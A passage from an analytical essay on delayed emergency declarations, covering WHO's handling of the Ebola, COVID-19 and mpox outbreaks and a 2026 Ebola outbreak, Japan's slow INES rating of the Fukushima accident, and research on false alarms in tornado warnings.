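WHO's headquarters had the information by June, though Guinea's counting hid part of it. Doubt was more reasonable in the spring. Pierre Rollin, an Ebola specialist at the US disease agency, came home from Guinea in May believing that cases had peaked. At a London meeting the same month, David Heymann, a veteran of several Ebola outbreaks, argued that with proper hygiene the virus was too deadly to keep spreading. Both experts made the same mistake with no trade to protect. Their views are weaker support for waiting after early June, when the outbreak had passed the previous record.

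The emails and memos contain reasons for delay that had nothing to do with how dangerous the virus was. Some of them, such as needless damage to trade, were proper for WHO to consider. Briand later said that for a developing country a declaration was "sort of a death warrant". WHO also needed governments' cooperation to get its teams to patients, so an angry government could make the outbreak worse. The fear about the pilgrimage is harder to justify, at least where the concern was political trouble for Guinea's government. Large gatherings spread disease, which would have been a reason to declare sooner.

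The advice against convening an Emergency Committee is the most damaging part. The committee only advises, so a meeting would not have committed WHO to anything, and officials waiting for better information should have wanted one. Briand, Fukuda and their colleagues instead treated the meeting itself as a provocation, which suggests that the strength of the evidence was not their only concern.

WHO had declared other emergencies sooner, including one over polio in May 2014 under the same Director-General and treaty. But states must always report polio, so this contrast also fits Abeysinghe's explanation that the rules favour certain kinds of disease. Staff were also stretched. At a meeting on 2 June, WHO scientist Stephane Hugonnet said the agency was "overwhelmed with outbreaks".

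Officials expected a declaration to cause economic and diplomatic losses and gave those losses as reasons to wait. Harris's claim that politics played no role is hard to reconcile with the memo. The documents do not show that anyone was protecting a job or a budget, and most of the losses they describe would have fallen on poor countries. Oyewale Tomori, a former WHO employee who joined its Ebola Emergency Committee, said WHO tended to reward staff who deferred to local authorities. If he was right, a cautious memo may also have helped its writer's career, but this is one person's account.

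### Congo, COVID-19 and mpox

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who became Director-General in 2017, made the next three contested decisions. Officials in the Democratic Republic of the Congo announced an Ebola outbreak in the east of the country on 1 August 2018. The Emergency Committee advised against a declaration in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019. By the June meeting, the virus had crossed into Uganda. The committee's acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said there was little to gain from declaring and potentially a lot to lose, because other countries might restrict travel and trade. Tedros declared an emergency on 17 July 2019, after a case reached Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border.

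Aavitsland's statement is better evidence of the mechanism than the leaked memos because he gave the reason publicly, so nobody had to infer it. It also makes a cover-up unlikely. The committee thought it was protecting Congo, but it had to advise on whether the outbreak met the definition of a PHEIC, and that definition does not include whether other governments will behave badly afterwards.

The delay over COVID-19 was much shorter. WHO learned of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, partly because there were few cases abroad. The committee met again on 30 January, after the virus had begun to spread between people in other countries, and Tedros declared an emergency that day. WHO again recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. The next day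 the United States announced that it would bar most foreign travellers who had recently been in China.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's member states requested, reported in 2021 that WHO could have declared the COVID-19 emergency a week sooner, at an earlier meeting in January. The panel was at least as critical of governments, many of which waited to see what would happen after the declaration, and it described February 2020 as a lost month. Trade concerns are less clearly a cause of delay here than in Congo. The committee members who wanted to wait could point to real gaps in the data, and honest people with different thresholds for declaring an emergency would be expected to disagree.

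In June 2022 the committee advised against declaring mpox an emergency, and in July it was still divided. Director-General Tedros declared one on 23 July anyway, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's backing. Some members opposed to declaring had raised a concern other than lost trade. They feared that a declaration would increase the stigma against men who have sex with men, who made up most of the patients.

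| Outbreak | First report | Declared | Interval | Emergency Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days | First met in August and supported declaring |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 days | Advised against three times, then supported |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days | Divided, then supported a week later |
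| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 days | Advised against, then divided |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 days | Met after the declaration and agreed |

The intervals are a rough guide, because an outbreak may be small when first reported or may have spread unseen for months. Checking whether committees applied the same criteria to similar events would be a better comparison. In a 2020 study for *BMJ Global Health*, Lucia Mullen and colleagues read 66 committee statements on nine events and found that committees often applied the criteria vaguely and inconsistently, and often did not explain which criteria an event had met.

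This makes the comparison less useful as a test of motive, because a late decision may be just another inconsistency. Vague statements also let members act on fears about trade without having to defend them. Mullen and colleagues worked from the published statements, so they could not tell whether inconsistency or fear about trade explained a late decision.

### A declaration in two days

In May 2026 Tedros declared another Ebola emergency two days after laboratories confirmed an outbreak in Congo's Ituri province, before any committee had met. According to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the province had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Uganda had found two more cases in its capital, Kampala, with no apparent link between them. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much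 larger than the reported counts. Tedros decided that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency.

The Director-General declared the PHEIC after consulting the health ministers of both countries. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. In remarks that WHO (2026) published the next day, he said that no Director-General had previously declared a PHEIC before convening a committee, and that he had done so because the situation was urgent.

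The contrast with 2018–19 is striking because the Director-General was the same, the disease was closely related and both outbreaks were in eastern Congo. Spread into Uganda cannot fully explain the difference, since the earlier outbreak had also reached Uganda by June 2019. The danger looked greater in 2026 because doctors had no vaccine against Bundibugyo, a rarer species of the virus, whereas they had one against the species in the earlier outbreak. Tedros had also been criticized over COVID-19, which may have made him more worried about missing an emergency. Two outbreaks are too few to tell how much each factor mattered.

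WHO's speed led to a small error. Its first statement included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, Congo's capital, and the Los Angeles Times' *WHO declares global health emergency over Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda* (2026) reported it as a sign of possible wider spread. The patient later tested negative, and WHO corrected the statement. The error did not affect the decision, because the Kampala cases already showed international spread.

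Travel restrictions followed, as usual. WHO told every country to keep its borders open, because closures push travellers onto unmonitored crossings, but by 20 May the United States had barred citizens of Congo and Uganda, among others (Anderson, 2026, *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat But Not a Global Pandemic Risk*). The affected governments also accepted disruption at home. Uganda postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw up to two million people. In 2014, by contrast, fear of disrupting a pilgrimage had counted against declaring an emergency.

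Even this fast declaration came late in the epidemic. WHO's Anaïs Legand said the virus had probably started spreading a couple of months earlier. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing", and Tedros replied that governments are responsible for finding outbreaks and WHO only supports them. The causes of the delay that Anderson lists have little to do with trade. Fighting had displaced more than 100,000 people, and the early symptoms looked like malaria or typhoid. The usual test was designed for a different Ebola species and missed this one. Samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to the only laboratory in the country that could identify it. If Legand's estimate is right, detection took about 30 times as long as the decision to declare.

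### Would earlier declarations have changed the outcome?

Officials who defended the 2014 delay said a declaration would have achieved little. Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola response, told the Associated Press that people had reacted to the declaration by restricting travel, when WHO had hoped they would send staff and money. Matthieu Kamwa, a former WHO doctor who had worked on an earlier outbreak in Congo, answered that "people died because things were not done". Joanne Liu, president of Doctors Without Borders, thought a declaration mattered because it made the epidemic impossible to ignore.

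The formula for the declaration threshold can express their disagreement. Suppose a declaration causes trade losses of f whether or not the emergency is real, and prevents harm of B if it is real. Declaring is then worthwhile when p > f/B, where p is the probability that the emergency is real. With f = 1 and B = 10, the threshold is 0.1, the same as for society in the earlier example. If the declaration prevents only a fifth as much harm, B is 2 and the threshold rises to 0.5. If B is less than 1, WHO should not declare even when it is certain the emergency is real. Briand's position in June 2014 amounted to assuming a low B and a high f, and on those assumptions she was right to wait.

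Help arrived after the 2014 Ebola declaration. The United States committed 3,000 troops in September, Cuba sent more than 400 health workers, and China sent a 59-person laboratory team. The United Nations set up an Ebola mission about a month after the declaration, and CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, credits the mission with improving logistics and persuading other countries to contribute. But the epidemic had also grown and reached new countries by then, so governments might have sent help without a declaration.

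As an illustration, if the epidemic was doubling every four weeks and a declaration in June would have brought the same help just as quickly, a 65-day delay would mean about five times as many patients when help arrived. But foreign governments might have sent much less help in early June, when the outbreak had killed far fewer people and had not yet spread by air travel. An earlier declaration would probably have saved lives, but the order of events alone doesn't show how many.

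Later declarations give the sceptics some support. When WHO declared an emergency over mpox in Africa in 2024, experts said at the time that it did little to speed tests, medicines and vaccines to the affected countries, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Independent Panel's criticism of February 2020 also supports the sceptics, because declaring an emergency a week earlier in January would have made little difference to governments that then waited several more weeks to act.

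The 2026 epidemic is the strongest evidence that a prompt declaration is not enough on its own. By 17 November, WHO had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in Congo, across 67 health zones in eight provinces. When the committee met in August, Uganda, which was under the same declaration, had found no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Uganda started with a few imported cases and was not fighting a war in the affected area, while in Congo the disease had been spreading undetected for months among people fleeing the fighting. The declaration may still have helped in Congo, where the toll could have been higher without it. On 27 November WHO updated its recommendations and called for better security and faster research.

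## Fukushima's rating: a severity scale applied by an agency with a stake

Japan took a month to give the Fukushima Daiichi accident the level on the nuclear scale, INES, that its radioactive releases had probably reached within the first week. Rating an accident should be easier than declaring an outbreak, because a government that declares an outbreak can expect to lose trade, while an INES level does not trigger any powers or border closures. But the regulator that chose the rating, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so it had a reason to prefer a low number.

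### Four ratings in a month

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami flooded the emergency generators that its cooling systems needed. Without cooling, nuclear fuel overheats and melts. Kobori reported in the Asahi Shimbun newspaper (*Fukushima crisis initially categorized as 'incident,' not accident*) that NISA rated the events level 3, a "serious incident", at 12:30 a.m. on 12 March. A hydrogen explosion blew apart the building around Unit 1 that afternoon, and by night NISA had raised the rating to level 4, the lowest level classed as an accident on INES.

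| Date in 2011 | Level | What NISA rated |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March, 12:30 a.m. | 3 | The situation at the plant |
| 12 March, night | 4 | The situation after the explosion at Unit 1 |
| 18 March | 5 for each of Units 1, 2 and 3 | Damage to each reactor core |
| 12 April | 7 for Units 1, 2 and 3 together | Total release to the air |

On 18 March, NISA also rated Unit 4, whose spent fuel pool had lost its cooling, separately at level 3, and it kept that rating in April. All these ratings were provisional. In its notice of 12 April, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), NISA said it would decide the official level after a panel of specialists had evaluated the accident.

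### How a release becomes a level

Raters score an event on three criteria and take the highest score. Failed safety systems can rate at most level 3, and damage inside the plant, such as a melted core, at most level 5. Only the third criterion, effects on people and the environment, can reach levels 6 and 7, which depend entirely on how much radioactive material has escaped into the air.

Releases are measured in terabecquerels (TBq), each a trillion radioactive decays per second. A terabecquerel of caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years, exposes people to far more radiation over time than one of iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days. Raters therefore convert each substance into the amount of iodine-131 that would give the same dose. Under the IAEA manual, they multiply caesium-137 by 40 and count noble gases such as xenon as practically zero. The manual defines level 7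 as the equivalent of "more than several tens of thousands" of terabecquerels of iodine-131. For consistency, it suggests boundaries of about 500 TBq between levels 4 and 5, 5,000 between 5 and 6, and 50,000 between 6 and 7.

NISA estimated that the plant had released 130,000 TBq of iodine-131 and 6,100 TBq of caesium-137. The calculation is

130,000 + (40 × 6,100) = 374,000 TBq

which NISA published as 370,000. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government panel that oversaw the industry, made a higher estimate. NISA's notice gives both, with Chernobyl for comparison:

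| In TBq | NISA | Nuclear Safety Commission | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 | 130,000 | 150,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Caesium-137 | 6,100 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| Caesium-137 as iodine-131 | 240,000 | 480,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Total | 370,000 | 630,000 | 5,200,000 |
| Share of Chernobyl's total | 7% | 12% | 100% |

NISA's estimate is seven times the threshold for level 7, and the commission's is nearly thirteen times. The manual includes a worked example of a reactor fire much like the 1957 one at Windscale in Britain. The fire in the example released the equivalent of at most 2,300 TBq and is rated level 5. Fukushima had released about 160 times as much by NISA's estimate, but it was also rated level 5 until 12 April.

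Rating each reactor separately can give a lower level than rating the whole site. If three reactors on one site each release the equivalent of 40,000 TBq, each rates level 6, but their combined release of 120,000 TBq rates level 7. Because each level covers a tenfold range, splitting a release among three reactors can lower the rating by at most one level. At Fukushima, separate ratings could not have lowered the level if NISA had counted the release, because at least one of the three reactors must have released at least a third of the total, or 123,000 TBq, which is level 7 by itself.

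The level 5 ratings were low because NISA rated the damage to each core, which can't score above 5, and left out the radioactive release. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014), which includes lessons from Fukushima, tells countries that when one disaster hits several reactors on a site, they should add up the releases from all of them but rate damage inside the plant reactor by reactor. By that method, level 5 was right for the damage to each core but was only a minimum for the accident as a whole.

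### Reasons to suspect the regulator

NISA was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which was responsible for promoting the nuclear industry. The World Socialist Web Site (2012), a partisan outlet, made this point in its account of a parliamentary inquiry, and NISA's notice of the level 7 rating lists its contact as "NISA/METI". The ten-member commission appointed by Japan's parliament held 900 hours of hearings and reported in 2012. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, it found that the relationship between NISA and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had amounted to "regulatory capture", meaning that NISA had stopped supervising the company effectively. The commission called the accident "manmade" and attributed it to collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, according to the conclusions reproduced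 in beSpacific's *Report*.

The findings about capture and collusion are about the years before the accident, when regulators and TEPCO knew a tsunami could flood the backup power supplies and did nothing. These findings make it plausible that NISA would also protect the industry's reputation during the accident, but they are not evidence about how it chose the ratings.

The timing of the release looks worse for NISA. *Japan on defense over disaster* (2011), a New York Times story in the Star Tribune, reported that the new rating rested largely on computer models showing heavy emissions of iodine and caesium from 14 to 16 March. Most of the material had therefore probably escaped before NISA announced level 5 on 18 March. Time (2011) reported that the plant had at one point been releasing 10,000 TBq of iodine-131 "for several hours". Even if that was the total, it was twice the upper boundary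 of level 5, without counting the caesium. If it was an hourly rate, the plant would have reached the lower boundary of level 7 in five hours.

Foreign regulators had also been more pessimistic. France's nuclear safety authority argued for level 5 or 6 on 14 March, when Japan's rating was still 4, according to Merrifield. The United States told its citizens to stay 50 miles (80 kilometres) from the plant, although Japan had ordered evacuation only within 12 miles, The National's *Japanese agency raises Fukushima crisis level on atomic scale* reported. This advice was not a severity rating, and American officials could be more cautious because they did not have to find homes for everyone within 50 miles. The scholarly article *Mobilizing Nuclear Bias*, which draws on interviews with officials and nuclear experts, describes how diplomacy helped keep disagreements between Japan and foreign governments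 quiet.

Since then the IAEA has advised other countries not to second-guess a rating, because only the organisations managing the accident have the detailed information. That reason is generally sensible, but the advice also removes one of the few outside checks on a regulator with a conflict of interest. In March 2011 the French authority had less information than NISA, but its rating was closer to the final level, though one case doesn't prove that outsiders usually rate accidents more accurately.

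Seiji Shiroya, a member of the Nuclear Safety Commission, gave the most direct evidence when he explained the delay on the day of the level 7 announcement. He said the early computer models had large margins of error. He also said that some foreigners had fled Japan when there seemed to be little risk, and that by choosing level 7 immediately "we could have triggered a panicked reaction".

### The word "meltdown"

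TEPCO more clearly played down the accident, though it had no authority over the rating. On 14 March 2011 it told the authorities that a computer simulation showed damage to 25–55 percent of the fuel. Its own manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5 percent, but TEPCO avoided the word in public until May, when another simulation showed that almost all the fuel in one reactor had melted, according to *TEPCO head blamed for late mention of 'meltdown'*.

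The manual's definition of a meltdown became public in February 2016. TEPCO then commissioned three lawyers to investigate, and that June they found that Masataka Shimizu, its president during the accident, had told his deputy not to use the word "meltdown" at news conferences. The company had broken no law. On 21 June its president, Naomi Hirose, admitted that TEPCO had concealed the meltdowns, and TEPCO (2016) apologised for its earlier leadership.

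The lawyers thought it highly likely that the government had pressed Shimizu over what the company disclosed. According to The Japan Times (2016), they reported that someone in government was unhappy that TEPCO had released a photograph of the wrecked Unit 1 building without first warning officials. *DPJ leaders deny urging cover-up of Fukushima meltdown* reports that Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman in 2011, called such a request "unthinkable" and criticised the lawyers for not finding out who had supposedly made it. Edano had his own reputation to defend, and TEPCO gained from an inquiry that shared the blame with politicians. The instruction is well established, but the pressure behind it is an inference.

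The authorities already had TEPCO's damage estimate on 14 March. The scale puts a core at level 5 when more than a few percent of its radioactive contents have escaped from the fuel. That differs from the amount of fuel damaged, but the IAEA now advises that level 5 is likely to be right when raters are reasonably confident that cooling has failed across the core. NISA could probably have announced "at least level 5" four days sooner.

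### Why an honest regulator might have waited

Nobody can directly measure a release like Fukushima's. The plant lost power to its instruments within hours, so officials could not determine the condition of the reactors. The IAEA later reconstructed what raters could have known in the first days and found that the loss of cooling justified level 3 immediately. Core damage might have justified a rating as high as level 5, and the release could have been anywhere from 0 to 7, so the only accurate rating was a range from 3 to 7. The *Interim Report* (2011) of the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations listed problems with the initial radiation monitoring among the failures of the response.

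NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission therefore had to model the release. NISA started from an analysis of the state of the reactors, while the commission worked backwards from measurements of iodine and caesium in the environment. Their caesium figures still differed by a factor of two in April, so the first attempts in March must have been rougher.

The two estimates were close enough to choose a level, though. If NISA's April figure had been ten times too high, the true release would have been 37,000 TBq, or level 6. Level 5 would have been correct only if the figure had been about 74 times too high. Uncertainty in the March models may have been a good reason not to announce level 7, but it was a better reason to announce a range than to keep the rating at 5.

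The government and TEPCO responded to the accident without waiting for the rating. According to the interim report's chronology, TEPCO reported an emergency condition under Article 15 of Japan's nuclear emergency law at about 17:12 on 11 March, less than two hours after the tsunami. The government evacuated people within 20 kilometres long before NISA had an estimate of the release, and it decided on the wider evacuation the day before the rating was raised to level 7. NISA staff could reasonably have thought that refining a rating meant for public communication was less urgent than dealing with the reactors.

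A higher number also risked misleading people. On 15 April the Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* (2011) complained that "many people may misunderstand the news". It pointed out that conditions at the plant had not changed, radiation nearby was falling, and the release was a tenth of Chernobyl's. As a body of nuclear specialists, the society had an interest in defending nuclear power, but it was right on these points. Its claim that the effect on the environment was "quite small" was harder to defend, since the government had decided four days earlier to evacuate more villages.

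The society also said that nobody had reported radiation injuries, and credited the evacuation. Merrifield similarly thought that prompt evacuation and food controls justified a lower rating than Chernobyl's. By design, INES ratings of large accidents don't reflect such successes. They are based on the release of radioactive material because, according to the IAEA manual, an efficient evacuation would otherwise make a very serious accident look minor.

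A stronger criticism is that the scale stops at 7. If its tenfold steps continued, level 8 would begin at 500,000 TBq and level 9 at 5 million. Fukushima would then be level 7 on NISA's estimate or level 8 on the Nuclear Safety Commission's, and Chernobyl would be level 9. Wikipedia's *International Nuclear Event Scale* describes an alternative with no upper limit, which calculates an accident's magnitude as log₁₀(20R), where R is the release in terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent. On that scale, Fukushima's magnitude is 6.9 on NISA's estimate or 7.1 on the commission's, and Chernobyl's is 8.0.

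The same level can also cover very different events. According to the Wikipedia entry, a core meltdown at a Swiss research reactor in Lucens and the Windscale fire are both rated level 5, although only Windscale contaminated a significant area outside the site. The conversion to iodine-131 covers only releases into the air, so NISA's total did not include the radioactive water that Merrifield describes flowing from Unit 2 into the sea.

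An official who knew all this could have hesitated in good faith to give the accident the same number as Chernobyl. NISA easily addressed this problem in April by putting the 10 percent comparison directly after the new rating in its notice. In March, it could have published a provisional range with a similar comparison.

### Applying the test of motive to the rating

The ratings of 12 March show little sign of a motive to downplay the accident. NISA announced them within a day or so, with hardly any information, though it should have said "at least level 3". Kenji Sumita, a nuclear engineer at Osaka University, told Kobori that the assessment was faulty in hindsight but admitted that such a fast-changing situation was difficult to rate. The move to level 5 is harder to excuse, because officials waited four days after receiving TEPCO's figures and could have issued a provisional rating at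 any time.

Whether officials held back a higher rating during the 25 days between level 5 and level 7 depends on when they first saw an estimate above 50,000 TBq. Shiroya's explanation implies that models existed well before April, but the Star Tribune story doesn't date them. If the first usable result came in early April, NISA acted fairly quickly. If it came in the week after 18 March, officials left the public with a rating they had reason to believe was at least one level too low. Dated copies of the model results would largely settle this.

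Shiroya's remark about panic is evidence that the decision had a reason unrelated to the size of the release. Avoiding panic was not an obviously selfish reason, since needless flight can hurt people, but it is not one of the INES criteria, and the IAEA wants a quick provisional rating to prevent rumours. However, Shiroya was explaining the decision afterwards and did not work for NISA.

The Nuclear Safety Commission was outside the ministry, yet one of its members defended the delay by saying that a high rating might cause panic. Officials can be reluctant to alarm people even when they aren't responsible for promoting an industry. NISA's place in the ministry may have made it more willing to wait, but none of the inquiry findings described above connects the promotion of nuclear power to the choice of a level. Japan replaced NISA after the accident, and the agency's failure to prevent the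 disaster was a much stronger reason for doing so than its handling of the rating.

There is no good comparison with other accidents, because Chernobyl and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States both happened before experts developed the scale in 1990. At Fukushima, NISA took hours to issue low ratings and weeks to issue a high one. Either a regulator protecting the industry or an honest one could have behaved this way, because the loss of cooling was obvious at once and the release was not.

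The most likely explanation is that real uncertainty accounts for the first week, and that a wish to avoid alarm then helped to keep the rating at 5 for part of the next three and a half weeks. Even without a cover-up, the agency had an incentive to wait, because there was no penalty for a late rating and raising it meant withdrawing an earlier, more reassuring one.

### What the delay cost

The late rating probably exposed few people, if any, to extra radiation, because the government used measured and forecast doses, not the rating, to decide on evacuation. The evacuation beyond 20 kilometres was also late. On 11 April, monitoring teams still measured up to 25 microsieverts an hour in the eastern part of Fukushima prefecture more than 30 kilometres from the plant, according to the IAEA. Someone who stayed outdoors at that rate would receive 0.6 millisieverts a day and reach the government's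 limit of 20 millisieverts in about a month. The government planned to move people out over the following month, although the heaviest emissions had ended on 16 March. An earlier estimate of the release might have sped up both the rating and the evacuation.

The delay did more damage to public understanding. NISA raised the rating by two levels on a day when the plant was fairly stable, so people could easily think the accident had just become much worse. Prime Minister Naoto Kan went on television that evening to talk about rebuilding the country and ended up denying that his government had hidden anything. The Washington Times (2011) reported that he also had to explain that emissions were falling. If NISA had said in March that the accident was at least level 5 and possibly level 7, people would still have been alarmed, but at a time when the danger was greatest and alarm was more useful.

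Some of the damage to official credibility was already visible on 12 April, when Junichi Matsumoto, a senior TEPCO executive, told reporters that the release could eventually exceed Chernobyl's. The plant would have had to emit another 7 to 13 times what it had already released, depending on which official estimate was right. Hidehiko Nishiyama, NISA's deputy director general, said he could not understand the company's position, and guessed that TEPCO did not want to seem optimistic. TEPCO had avoided the word "meltdown" in March. If Nishiyama was right, the company now thought it safer to exaggerate.

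## Alarm fatigue and the fear of a false alarm

Officials who delay declaring an emergency often argue that if they raise an alarm and nothing happens, people will ignore the next one. Researchers use "alarm fatigue" or "the cry-wolf effect" to mean a weaker response to warnings after repeated false alarms. If the effect is strong, even an official with no private interest should demand better evidence before declaring an emergency. It is also a convenient excuse, because nobody can check a claim about future harm when it is made.

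### How a false alarm could weaken the next warning

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz argued in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf* that people act on a warning because they believe it, and that each false alarm weakens their belief a little. At the next warning, some people stay put or wait for a neighbour to confirm the danger, and in a real emergency that delay can kill them. Breznitz tested this by telling volunteers that a painful electric shock was coming and then cancelling it. Each false alarm lowered their trust in the warnings, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. Embarrassment may add to the effect. *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note by Mackie from University College London, cites Breznitz for the point that people who obey a false alarm can feel foolish and think they wasted their effort.

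The shock experiments show that false alarms can reduce trust, but not whether fewer people would take shelter. Unlike laboratory volunteers, who know little beyond what the experimenter tells them, people at home can look at the sky or ring a friend. They may also stay put for reasons unrelated to trust. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) lists travel costs, dangerous roads and fear of looters.

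### Three studies of tornado warnings

Tornado warnings are useful for studying false alarms because the US National Weather Service issues many of them and checks each one afterwards. Nationally, about three in four warnings are false alarms, a proportion known as the false alarm ratio.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used a regression to compare the casualties of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 with the false alarm ratio in the area each one struck, holding other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, depending on how they defined the area and the period. They also estimated that the fall in the national ratio over those years had cut deaths by 4% to 11%.

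Even so, they did not conclude that forecasters should warn less. Longer advance warning saved about as many people as a lower false alarm ratio, so the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by trading one for the other.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) studied what people did when they heard a warning, which casualty figures don't show. Between 2008 and 2010 they telephoned 804 households after 17 severe weather events, finishing each round within about a month so that memories were fresh. They compared people's reports of whether they had done anything to protect themselves against the county's official false alarm ratio over three years. Each one-percentage-point increase in the ratio was associated with a small but statistically significant fall in protective action. For a 10-point increase, their coefficient implies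 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

People did not seem to know that their county had a high false alarm ratio. Nearly 65% rated how common false alarms were in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although the official ratio was above half in most places. People who thought false alarms were common behaved no differently from those who thought them rare. Fatigue might affect people even if they can't say how often they have heard false alarms, but something else about the high-ratio counties could also explain their lower response.

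*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) did not find that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to act on tornado warnings. It drew on four online surveys, conducted in the summer of 2016, of 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states, the region where tornadoes kill the most Americans. Neither a county's official false alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, nor the number of warnings predicted whether respondents reported acting on a past warning. Respondents estimated the ratio at 39% on average, when the true average was about 87%. Each additional percentage point in a respondent's estimate was associated with about 1% higher odds of having acted.

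| Study | Evidence | Measure of response | Result where official ratios were higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | US tornadoes, 1986–2004 | Deaths and injuries | More deaths and injuries |
| Trainor and colleagues | 804 telephone interviews after 17 events, 2008–2010 | Actions people reported within weeks | Less protective action |
| Lim and colleagues | Four online surveys of 4,162 people, 2016 | Actions people recalled from a past tornado | No detectable difference |

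### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things. Deaths depend on what everyone did, including people who would never answer a survey, but also on how sturdy people's homes are and how precise the warning was. If tornadoes are harder to detect in some areas, forecasters may issue both more false alarms and vaguer warnings there, and the vagueness could cause the deaths. Surveys measure behaviour more directly, but respondents may misremember or overstate how well they responded. Only 11% of the phone numbers that Trainor and colleagues tried led to an interview, and about a third of the people they reached were over 65.

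Chance alone is a poor explanation for the conflict between the two studies. The standard errors that Lim and colleagues report for their first two surveys are consistent with anything from 3% lower to 15% higher odds of acting when a county's false alarm ratio is 10 points higher. The 18% fall that Trainor and colleagues found is well outside that range. But their 804 respondents lived in only 17 places, and people in the same place share the same ratio. The study is therefore closer to a comparison of 17 cases than of 804, and its estimate is probably less certain than it looks.

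The null result has two weaknesses. Counties in the 2016 surveys had received only about 13 tornado warnings each over five years, and for about 30% of respondents every one had been false. A false alarm ratio based on so few warnings depends heavily on chance, which tends to hide any real effect. The ratios were also mostly high, so if people lose trust mainly in the first few false alarms, comparing ratios of 80% and 100% would miss the effect.

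Official and perceived false alarm ratios can differ because the Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if the tornado touches down outside the warned area or at another time. Someone who watched the funnel cloud pass over the next town would call that a good warning. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable prediction that did not come true, while 35% described an alarm raised without good reason, and a few of those accused forecasters of lying. If only unjustified alarms weaken trust, the official ratio greatly overstates how often people hear one.

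The area covered by a warning also shrank between the studies. Until October 2007 the Weather Service warned whole counties, many of whose residents were nowhere near the storm, according to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*. The newer warnings cover an area 70% to 75% smaller. All the tornadoes Simmons and Sutter studied date from the county-wide era, when a resident could hear a siren, see clear sky and reasonably decide that sirens meant little. Over-warning also takes up people's time, whether or not it causes fatigue. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings* reports that Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004.

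High perceived false alarm ratios may be linked to more protective action because taking action raises the perceived ratio. People who hide in a bathroom for half an hour and then find the garden undisturbed have more reason to remember the false alarm than people who slept through it.

Together, the tornado studies support a modest effect that appears in some places and not others. Lim and colleagues advise undecided forecasters to issue the warning. That seems right for tornadoes, because sheltering takes minutes and people can soon see whether the danger was real.

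### What experiments add

Experiments can isolate the effect of false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), volunteers decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer program. False alarms reduced how often people followed the advice, but only moderately, and lowering the false alarm rate did not significantly improve compliance. Giving people the probability of freezing did more, raising both trust and compliance, Insurance Journal reported.

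Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues also tested the effect of missed emergencies. In their online experiment, described in Nautilus, participants received ten seasonal forecasts and decided each time how many points to spend on protection. They spent less when the forecaster raised many false alarms than when the forecaster was accurate, which is the cry-wolf effect. When the forecaster often missed extreme seasons, they spent more, whatever the forecast, because they stopped trusting forecasts of a safe season. Failing to warn of a real emergency therefore damages credibility too, a risk that officials who worry about alarm fatigue seldom mention.

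People may also be more tolerant of false alarms than officials assume. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee ran a laboratory experiment to measure how much people would pay for warnings of varying accuracy. People paid less for worse warnings, but the drop was smaller than theory predicts, and when the bad event was unlikely they under-reacted to the cost of false alarms in particular. However, decisions about small sums of money are weak evidence of how people would respond to a hurricane, and people who pay for a warning won't necessarily obey it.

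### The 2009 influenza pandemic

An institution can also become wary after a false alarm, even if the public does not. The usual example is WHO's handling of H1N1 influenza in 2009.

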